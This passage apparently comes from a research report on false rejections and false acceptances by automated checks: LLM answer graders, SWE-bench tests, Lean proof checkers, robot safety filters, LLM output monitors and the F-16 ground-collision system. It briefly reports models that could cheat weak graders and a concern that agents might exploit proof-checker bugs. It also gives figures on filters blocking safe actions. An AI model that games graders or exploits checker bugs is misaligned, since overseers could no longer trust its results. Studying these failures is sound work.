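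The researchers then tested many language-model graders on deliberately worthless answers, and one accepted 44% of answers made up of empty symbols. Larger graders were usually harder to fool, but size alone didn't solve the problem. The small grader that had worked well in training accepted 24% of the empty-symbol answers, and the researchers suspect the model they were training was too weak to discover this. Graders that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning did much better. One accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of worthless answer, and a model trained with it showed no sign of cheating.

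Rule-based verifiers have loopholes too. *Checking the Checkers* describes one that accepts answers that are off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more. The harm from such errors depends on their pattern as well as their number. *Where the Verifier Fails* cites research in which consistent wrong acceptances led to anything from a plateau in performance to complete collapse. A model can learn to trigger a consistent error every time, which is hard to do with a random one.

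### Software tests written for one solution

Many software tests check for details of the solution their writer had in mind, so they can reject other solutions that work. This happens even though the tests run the code instead of comparing it with a reference.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was for a time the standard measure of AI coding ability. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported in an open-source project and a developer then fixed. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. That fix is checked with tests the model can't see, including those that accompanied the developer's fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, partly to remove tests that would reject valid solutions.

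In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company explains why it stopped reporting scores on the set. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read type information in Python code. The original developer had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, and the tests import it by name. A working solution with a different function name fails before the tests can examine what it does.
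- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. One developer had fixed three problems with a mathematical function at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and those are the most likely to have bad tests. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more. Both percentages are shares of tasks, so they don't directly measure how many correct solutions the tests rejected.

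Some of the flawed tests favoured a model that remembered the original fix over one that worked out its own solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of wrong rejections. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review 31 rejected solutions to 27 tasks. They found valid solutions for only one task, or 3.7%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

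METR mainly found the opposite error, where tests pass solutions that maintainers would reject. Maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed the tests and would have accepted only about half as many as the test scores suggested, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency. Some solutions did not work or broke other code, while others were just badly written. The adjustment for inconsistency was large because the maintainers, who were not told who wrote each solution, accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. Expert review is the usual remedy for a faulty automatic check, but here it would have rejected about a third of the fixes that earlier reviewers had approved.

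OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they are too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that leniency was the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but the tests always supplied one.

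According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. In one case, the original developer had moved some logic into a helper function. An AI agent wrote the same logic directly where it was needed, which was equally valid, but it failed because the tests required the helper. For another set of tasks, DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%, so better tests can reduce both kinds of error at once.

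None of these audits tested whether a rejected solution was better than the original developer's. They classified solutions only as correct or incorrect, so a faster or simpler fix counted the same as one that barely worked.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker can accept a new method as readily as a familiar one. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, a small program called the kernel checks each step. It accepts a step only if the rules allow it, given the axioms and what has already been proved. The kernel has no reference proof to compare with, so an argument no mathematician would have thought of passes if every step is valid.

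In November 2026, this kind of check settled the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Nobody had to understand those ideas or find them plausible before the proof could be certified. When AlphaGo played move 37, by contrast, experts could judge it only by their sense of what a good move looks like.

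The certification rests on four checks, which volunteers carried out:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it before the proof existed, and experts had vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this independently.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two separate tools compared them.
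4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. This check rules out the possibility that the author added the conclusion as an axiom.

The volunteers used several checkers because the kernel is a program and can contain bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, including his own, con-leche, come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

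Lean rejects correct mathematics if the author leaves out steps that a human reader would fill in. The author can always add them, but this used to take an enormous amount of work. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. AI has greatly reduced this work. In 2026, Anthropic's system took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

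A proof checker depends on people to state the theorem correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject every attempt to prove it, including a correct proof of the real theorem. The opposite mistake could make a statement trivial to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

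The proof may also establish a different theorem from the one advertised. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code in around 38 of those does not state the paper's main result, although OpenAI never said that it did. Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained the necessary definitions. The essential definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, take up about 5,600 lines. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

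## Safety filters around learned controllers

Engineers who put a learned controller in charge of a car or a robot arm can surround it with a smaller program called a safety filter. They prove that the filter keeps the machine safe whatever the controller proposes, but the proof relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings, and no such model is exact. For the proof to hold, they have to assume the worst about whatever they don't know, and each of those assumptions makes the filter block some actions that would have been safe.

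### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, the monitor hands control to a backup controller when the main controller proposes an unsafe action, instead of adjusting the action. The decision module makes this switch and, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, returns control to the main controller once the machine is safe and stable.

Engineers disagree about how much of a safety filter they need to verify. According to Hobbs and colleagues, some thoroughly verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic so that they can certify a main controller that current standards don't cover. Others make no assumptions about the backup in advance. Their software keeps simulating what the backup would do from the current state, and the machine can revert at any time to the latest safe simulated path.

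*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases the decision module's switching rule on the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. The module must switch to the backup before the machine leaves this set. Because the module checks only at intervals, designers commonly shrink the set by a margin equal to the state's fastest rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. A car moving at 20 m/s and checked every tenth of a second needs a 2-metre margin.

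This definition doesn't depend on what the main controller can do. If the main controller could recover from a state but the backup couldn't, the monitor still takes over before the machine reaches that state.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller can only brake, at a constant rate a. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs a distance of

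d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 20 m/s, a monitor that assumes braking at 3 m/s² demands 400/6, or about 67 metres. A car that actually brakes at 8 m/s² needs 400/16, or 25 metres. The monitor therefore vetoes every gap between 25 and 67 metres, although the car could still stop in time. The same assumption also limits speed. With 40 metres of clear road, the monitor allows about 15 m/s, while the car could safely do 25 m/s.

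The engineers may have chosen 3 m/s² to allow for rain, worn tyres and heavy loads, even though most journeys involve none of them. If they set the monitor to 8 m/s² and a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the takeover at 25 metres comes too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. A sensor that measured the available grip would let the monitor use a higher figure on dry roads without adding risk on wet ones.

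Improving the main controller wouldn't move the boundary. Even if it could reliably steer around an obstacle 20 metres away, the monitor would still take over at 67 metres, because the backup only brakes. Engineers can reduce this conservatism by improving the backup, learning more about the machine, or describing the recoverable states more precisely. Designers often approximate those states with a fixed ellipsoid. This takes little computation to check but stays conservative for nonlinear systems, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). Some architectures combine several fallback systems to recover from more states.

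### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a filter, called a shield, for controllers that learn by trial and error. They compute the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace any unsafe action the learner chooses.

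To compute the shield, the researchers treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move that the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still avoid every future violation, whatever moves the environment makes.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, because 6 litres might flow in during that time while nothing flows out. It would therefore block opening the valve at 95 litres even if the inflow and outflow both happened to be 1 litre a second, when the level wouldn't change and opening the valve would be harmless.

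Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible given the model. A shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far. A vaguer model is consistent with more environments, so a shield built on it blocks more actions that are safe in the real environment.

In experiments on grid worlds, a simulated car, a video game and the water tank, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. In one grid world, only a learner that submitted three actions in order of preference, and received no penalty for rejected ones, found the best route. The other shielded learners settled on worse routes. The shields in the grid worlds had an exact model, however, so those results can't show how much performance would be lost with a rough one.

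### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the main controller entirely, while a filter based on a control barrier function changes the proposed action only as much as it has to. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. It starts from a model of how the machine moves:

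ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The action is u. The function f(x) gives the change that would happen without any action, and g(x) gives the effect of the action. Engineers then choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every moment the filter solves this problem:

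minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² over all u in U,

subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The main controller proposes the action u_nom, and U is the set of actions the machine can carry out. The first line picks the action in U closest to u_nom, where ‖ ‖² means squared distance. In the second line, ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, which gives its sensitivity to each part of the state, so the left side is the rate at which h would change under action u. Engineers choose the positive constant α. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) explains that a machine that starts in the safe set stays there if some available action meets the condition in every state.

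For a robot that moves towards a wall at speed u and can change speed instantly, the condition becomes u ≤ αh, where h is the distance to the wall. At 4 metres with α at 0.5 per second, the filter cuts a proposed 3 m/s to 2 m/s. With α at 2 per second, the cap is 8 m/s and the proposal passes unchanged. Neither setting lets the robot hit the wall, but the smaller α makes the filter slow the robot earlier than necessary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar setting for industrial filters, many of which otherwise intervene only at the edge of the safe set.

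Distance alone wouldn't work as h for a car, which can't stop instantly. A suitable h would be the gap minus v²/(2a), where a is the assumed braking rate, so the filter would block the same 42-metre range of safe gaps that the monitor blocked.

A filter that makes the smallest correction now may need to make larger ones later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of future corrections to the filter. Over 100 collision-avoidance tests, the filter's interventions were on average about half the size of a conventional filter's. The safety condition stays the same, so a poor estimate can waste effort but doesn't make the machine less safe. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses another problem, in which filters create undesired equilibria where the machine is safe but comes to rest away from its goal.

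### Maximally permissive filters

A maximally permissive filter blocks an action only if no later behaviour could be relied on to prevent failure. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, call this the least-restrictive filter and define it with a safety value:

V(s) = max over π of [min over t of ℓ(s_t)].

Here s is the current state, π is a policy for choosing actions, and s_t is the state the policy reaches at time t. The margin ℓ measures how far a state is from failure, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative once failure has happened. V(s) is the smallest margin reached during the best possible recovery from s. If V(s) is negative, nothing can prevent failure. The filter allows any action that keeps V positive and otherwise substitutes the best recovery action. In the car example, the filter would account for steering as well as braking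 and use the tyres' actual grip.

Such a filter needs an accurate model because it leaves no margin for error. It intervenes too late if the model overestimates the brakes, and blocks safe actions if the model underestimates them. Designers who are unsure usually accept that some safe actions will be blocked. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) do so explicitly in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. They estimate the chance of each change of state as a range, and their monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. If the data allow a collision risk between 2% and 10%, it reports 10%. More data narrow the ranges, but a filter that keeps a machine out of unfamiliar states also stops it from collecting data there. The cooling controller's limits could cause the same problem.

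Pandya and colleagues tested how permissive a learned filter can be. They trained a small language model to guard AI agents that steered a simulated car, in a setting simple enough to approximate the ideal filter. The learned filter rejected only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, rejected 94% of them when prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning. But the learned filter also allowed 44% of the actions from which its own recovery manoeuvres would fail, because it overestimated what those manoeuvres could achieve.

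A safety filter that relies on an outdated model can be worse than no filter. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) compares filters for robots that handle deformable objects. In a transport task, 57.8% of runs were safe without a filter, 18.2% with a filter trained beforehand and not adapted to the current controller, and 80.2% with a filter that kept adapting during use.

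### Task success with and without a filter

Filters often reduce task performance only slightly when their model is accurate. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that used an exact simulator to look ahead before letting a robot act. Across eight combinations of controller and benchmark, the filter raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The largest change in task success was a fall from 88% to 83%, and on one benchmark success rose by nearly three points, though that could be chance. Robots outside a simulation never have an exact simulator, so these losses are probably close to the best case.

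The way a filter corrects a robot's actions also affects performance. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tests a filter that slows a robot near people without moving it off its planned path. The robot succeeded in about 80% of attempts, with or without the filter. It did much worse with a control barrier function filter, which often pushed it into positions that its training hadn't covered and from which it struggled to recover. In simulation, the success rate was 51% higher with the path-keeping filter.

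Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, report a filter that hardly ever intervened. It translates written laboratory rules, such as a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, into checks on a robot's proposed actions, then passes, modifies or blocks each action. It also caps each joint at 80% of its maximum speed, whether or not moving faster would be dangerous. In a simulated laboratory, the filter intervened in 0.07% to 0.42% of steps, and average success rose on all 14 tasks, including these four:

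| Task | Steps with an intervention | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object | 0.12% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Pouring | 0.31% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Heating a liquid | 0.29% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Cleaning a beaker | 0.42% | 8.3% | 15.0% |

The larger gains are uncertain, because success on the harder tasks varied by roughly 6 to 15 points between repetitions. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the filter reduced performance.

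The checks made more mistakes on cases that Yang and colleagues designed to be difficult. Even with correctly translated rules, the checks flagged 4 of 30 safe scenarios and missed 16 of 70 dangerous ones, because the system had no checks for those 16 hazards. When rules from unfamiliar sources were translated automatically, the rate of false interventions was 6.2%. A less accurate translator raised it to 11.3% and led to more unsafe events. The robot had learned each task from about 50 scripted demonstrations, so most of its proposals were probably routine. The low intervention rate therefore gives little idea of how often LabGuard would block a better method.

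A filter that intervenes often can still improve performance. Pandya and colleagues had their filter advise a simulated driver, played by a language model that was bad at the task. The filter intervened on 62.1% of steps, and the share of successful drives rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The researchers had supplied the safe action, so this test mainly measured whether the driver would follow the filter's advice. In another test, a monitor that could only stop the car didn't raise any agent's success rate above its rate without a monitor, because it offered no way to recover.

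Some developers train the controller with its filter already in place. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), controllers trained this way performed as well as unconstrained ones, and sometimes better. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes how such a controller learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The intervention rate is therefore a poor measure of lost performance. A car trained under the 3 m/s² assumption would learn to slow down early, so the monitor would rarely intervene even though the car would be slower than it needed to be.

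### Limiting false alarms in advance

Some monitors have a mathematical limit on how often they raise false alarms. Such a limit is hard to achieve because small error rates on single checks add up over a long run. A sequential test that is valid at any stopping time limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often the monitor checks.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a test to a learned danger score, D. D should be at least 1 in every unsafe state and should never rise on average while the machine runs. If both hold, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is no higher than the starting score. The test measures evidence against the null hypothesis that D still doesn't rise on average.

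The monitor keeps a running total M, which works like a gambler's money and starts at 1. After each step it multiplies M by

1 + w × (change in D),

where w is a stake chosen before the change is known, and small enough that M can't go below zero. With a stake of 2, a rise of 0.1 in D multiplies M by 1.2, and a fall of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. If the null hypothesis is true, M can't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that M ever reaches 1/ε to at most ε. A monitor that raises an alarm when M reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in each run. In simulations with a valid score, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

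This guarantee needs no calibration data, but it covers only runs in which the null hypothesis is true. Cao and colleagues tested one simulated system with a disturbance, added partway through each run, that made the danger score invalid. About 47% of runs raised an alarm, yet none became unsafe. The alarms were statistically correct, since the score was invalid, but stopping those runs would not have made them safer. A controller could cause the same problem by adopting a better strategy. If that strategy is safe but passes through states that the old score rates as riskier, D rises on average and the 5% limit no longer applies.

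The researchers also tried stopping a simulated robot arm at each alarm, after introducing faults such as rotated commands. They used a more sensitive setting that allowed more false alarms. The share of runs in which the arm left its permitted area fell from 46.1% to 10.6%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 6.7% to 5.6%. The faults already made most runs fail, so stopping the arm could not lower the completion rate by much.

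Conformal risk control sets the limit from past examples instead. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to monitor language models. A second model, the verifier, scores the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the researchers take n past outputs that they know to be good. If R(λ) is the share of these that the monitor would have flagged, they pick the highest λ for which

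n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and the term 1/(n + 1) corrects for chance variation in a small sample. With 99 good outputs and a limit of 5%, the monitor may flag up to four of them, because (4 + 1)/100 is 5%. With fewer than 19 good outputs, no threshold can meet that limit. The false-positive rate stays within the limit on average over possible sets of past outputs. The researchers also test a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen level of confidence, but this version usually needs more examples and catches fewer errors.

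The summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports results on mathematics problems for a system it calls CRC Monitor, with a limit of 20% on the share of correct solutions flagged. The monitor caught about 80% of wrong solutions from a weak model, which solved 26% of the problems, and about 75% from a stronger one, which solved 90%. The limit doesn't cover the share of alarms that are wrong, which rises with the model's strength, as it does for answer graders. If the monitor flagged the full 20% of correct solutions, about 8% of its alarms would be wrong for the weak model and about 71% for the stronger one.

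Conformal risk control assumes that the past examples and the new outputs come from the same distribution. A new model, or an old one that starts solving problems differently, breaks this assumption. The verifier may then give low scores to unfamiliar but correct reasoning, which can push the false-positive rate well above the limit. Sequential tests that rely on estimates can also fail. Schirmer and colleagues compared their monitor with a sequential test called e-valuator, which has to estimate how scores differ between good and bad outputs. On the weak model, one version of e-valuator exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%.

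Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average across all outputs, so a monitor could meet it while flagging most unconventional ones. Engineers could calibrate a separate threshold for these, but they would need at least 19 good examples to guarantee a 5% limit, and a new method starts with none.

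## Ground-collision systems that take over from pilots

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, for instance to fire at a target, and pull up only seconds before they would hit it. A safety filter with wide worst-case margins would interrupt them constantly. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) avoids this by waiting until a crash is almost inevitable before taking over. It rescued the unconscious F-16 student over Arizona in 2016.

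Engineers built the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation or a blackout. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

The Air Force had tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that F-16s had carried six different warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that other pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, add that even a pilot who hears a warning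 may misread it or fly the wrong recovery.

### From prediction to takeover

Auto GCAS works in four steps:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the software uses satellite and inertial navigation to find the aircraft's position on the map, and builds a profile of the highest ground ahead.
2. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. The recovery is always the same: roll the wings level, then pull up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
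3. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes control and flies the recovery.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the autopilot hands control back.

Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move together as a takeover approaches, and a warning sounds. DefenceTalk reports that the pilot can end the recovery at any time and can also turn the whole system off.

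The software compares the terrain with the recovery path, so it allows a steep dive at a hillside as long as a 5 g pull-up would still clear the hill. This makes it unusually tolerant of new ways of flying. It would allow a newly invented attack maneuver if the standard recovery remained possible throughout. A proxy check, such as a limit on dive angle, would be much more likely to block the maneuver.

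Some of the remaining false positives occur because the automatic recovery is a wings-level pull-up at 5 g. A pilot following a valley may plan to turn with it, but the system can still intervene because a wings-level pull-up would hit the ridge ahead. The aircraft can also pull more than 5 g. The first pilot saved by the system, in November 2014, pulled back on the stick during the recovery, reached 7 g and levelled out well above where the automatic manoeuvre would have.

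### Avoiding interference before avoiding the crash

The developers followed three rules, which Lyons and colleagues list in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011), Swihart, Barfield and colleagues defend making crash prevention the system's last priority, below preventing nuisance warnings. Under this order, if designers can prevent a certain kind of crash only by interrupting ordinary flying, they have to let it happen.

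The threshold formula B/(B + H) treats each decision separately, so it leaves out the chance that false takeovers will lead pilots to turn the system off. On that basis, even a small probability of a crash appears to justify a takeover, because a death is so much worse than a spoiled practice attack. Suppose one system prevents every crash while it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they turn it off for a quarter of their flying. If the risk is spread evenly, it prevents 75% of crashes. A second system that misses 2% of crashes but stays on all the time prevents 98%. The harm of a false takeover therefore includes the protection lost on later flights. That loss is probably larger than in the example, because pilots have most reason to turn the system off for low flying, where the risk is highest.

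The first rule covers takeovers that create a new danger. For example, a sudden pull-up could put the jet in the path of another aircraft. The laboratory later developed a combined system that accounts for both the ground and other aircraft.

### The nuisance budget

To find out when a takeover would count as interference, the developers measured when pilots pull up by choice. Test pilots flew towards terrain at many dive and bank angles and recovered at their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

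The developers' "nuisance budget" is the time between the moment a recovery stops feeling premature to the pilot and the last moment at which the aircraft's best recovery would just clear the ground. Burns put the pilots' limit at about 1.5 seconds. The team set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, which is too little for a pilot to recover unaided but enough for a computer.

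Waiting this long gives the monitor better evidence, because a pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will normally have pulled up already. Suppose the pilot has blacked out in one of 10,000 dives. Three seconds before the last chance to recover, all 10,000 aircraft are still diving, so a monitor that took over then would be wrong 9,999 times. If only one alert pilot leaves the pull-up until the last half-second, a monitor that waits until then takes over twice, saving the unconscious pilot and overriding the alert one unnecessarily. Unlike an ordinary change of threshold, the delay removes nearly all the false positives and, if the predictions are accurate, adds no misses.

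The method depends heavily on those predictions. Because it leaves only half a second to spare, a small error in the map or the predicted path can make the rescue fail. The method also needs a recovery that works quickly and almost every time, and few other fields have one.

The budget also reflects human pilots' habits. An autopilot that could safely start its pull-ups with half a second to spare would sometimes trigger a system set to act at 0.8 seconds. The designers would then have to measure the budget again for the autopilot, though they could gain less than a second.

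### Seconds instead of feet

Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground. The trouble with height is that the amount a pilot needs varies enormously with the dive. Over level ground, a pull-up loses roughly

height = v² × (1 − cos γ) / (g × (n − 1)),

where v is the aircraft's speed, γ the angle of the dive, g the acceleration due to gravity and n the load in g. The table applies this to a jet diving at 450 knots and recovering at 5 g. It ignores the time needed to roll level and build up to 5 g.

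| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height half a second before the last chance to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | about 70 ft | about 130 ft |
| 30° | about 600 ft | about 790 ft |
| 60° | about 2,240 ft | about 2,570 ft |

A monitor that always acted at 790 feet would be right for the 30-degree dive but far too late for the 60-degree one. Acting at 2,570 feet would save the pilot in the steep dive but interrupt the shallow one 19 seconds before the last chance to recover. A threshold of half a second works for all three dives, which no single height can do. Lyons and colleagues report that the same equation could approximate the acceptable timing for every type of aircraft, because the predicted recovery already accounts for how each one flies.

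Pilots also expect the recovery to be aggressive. In the formula, a 2 g pull-up loses four times as much height as a 5 g pull-up, so an autopilot that pulls up more gently has to take over earlier and is more likely to interrupt a pilot who was about to act.

Civil warning systems still use height, but LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, converted the industry standard for terrain warnings into seconds. For an aircraft in cruise, the standard requires a warning early enough to leave 200 feet of clearance if the pilot takes three seconds to respond. In a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, the warning must come at least 9 seconds before the last chance to recover. In a gentle descent of 250 feet per minute, it must come at least 51 seconds before, when hardly any pilot would consider the aircraft in danger.

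The standard also has rules about when a system must not warn, but these turned out to be very lenient. During flight tests of an automatic system on a small aircraft, the test pilots judged some of the takeovers to be nuisances. All of those takeovers complied with the rules, so a manufacturer that counted false positives by the standard would have reported none.

### The test pilots' views and the record in service

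Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they trusted or distrusted Auto GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. Their main worry had been that an automated system would interfere with their flying, and they became much more accepting once the tests had resolved that worry. They also valued its reliability, the warning arrowheads, and a recovery that matched their training.

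The interviewees were a small group who had seen the system work many times, and several of the interviewers' co-authors came from the organizations that developed it. Pilots in ordinary squadrons may see it differently. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots could trust the system too much. Pilots who expect to be rescued might fly more recklessly, or use the arrowheads to judge how low they can go.

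The developers designed Auto GCAS to prevent up to 98% of the crashes of this kind in the historical record. In its latest count, on the undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2021 no aircraft fitted with the system had crashed in this way. The laboratory's count doesn't include unneeded takeovers, so it can't show how well the nuisance budget works in daily use. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included people who had tested the system on fighters, say some nuisance is expected in military flying.

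### A version for small civil aircraft

Small private aircraft need automatic ground-collision avoidance more than fighters do. They accounted for over 95% of civil aviation deaths between 2000 and 2019, and Hook and colleagues estimate that the system could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in these aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has sponsored several studies of how to adapt it for them.

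LeClair and colleagues keep the three rules in the same order for civil aircraft and add numerical limits. They propose at most one nuisance takeover per 1,000 flight hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains, and at most one per ten hours in continuous flight much closer to the ground. They treat an erroneous takeover, such as one caused by a fault in the terrain map, as more serious than a nuisance takeover. If it creates a risk of collision, it should happen no more than once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours elsewhere.

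Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa tuned NASA software for the Cessna 172, a four-seat aircraft, and tested it. The software considers three recoveries: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It takes over only when the last remaining one is about to become impossible. The F-16 version has only the straight climb. The two extra recoveries allow the software to take over later, which partly makes up for the gentler manoeuvres of a civil autopilot.

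To measure how well the software protected the aircraft, the researchers had an autopilot fly a simulated Cessna towards the ground from 64,493 random starting conditions over southern California. The software took over 49,804 times, and 771 of those recoveries ended in a crash, so it succeeded 98.45% of the time. Many of the crashes happened close to stalling speed in steep mountains. The researchers had matched the software's predictions to the simulated aircraft and its autopilot, so a real Cessna with a different load might do somewhat worse.

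The results for nuisance takeovers were much less encouraging. The researchers took position records that Cessnas near Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles had broadcast between January and April 2021, estimated missing details such as the angle of bank, and calculated when the software would have taken over. It would have done so at least once on 34% of 8,241 flights. The software was never on board, so the test was like running a monitor without the power to block, and the records show that the pilots landed safely without it.

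The researchers counted 6,757 takeovers in 3,377 flight hours, or two an hour. This is twenty times the more lenient of the two limits LeClair and colleagues proposed, although those limits don't cover landings, when most of the takeovers would have happened.

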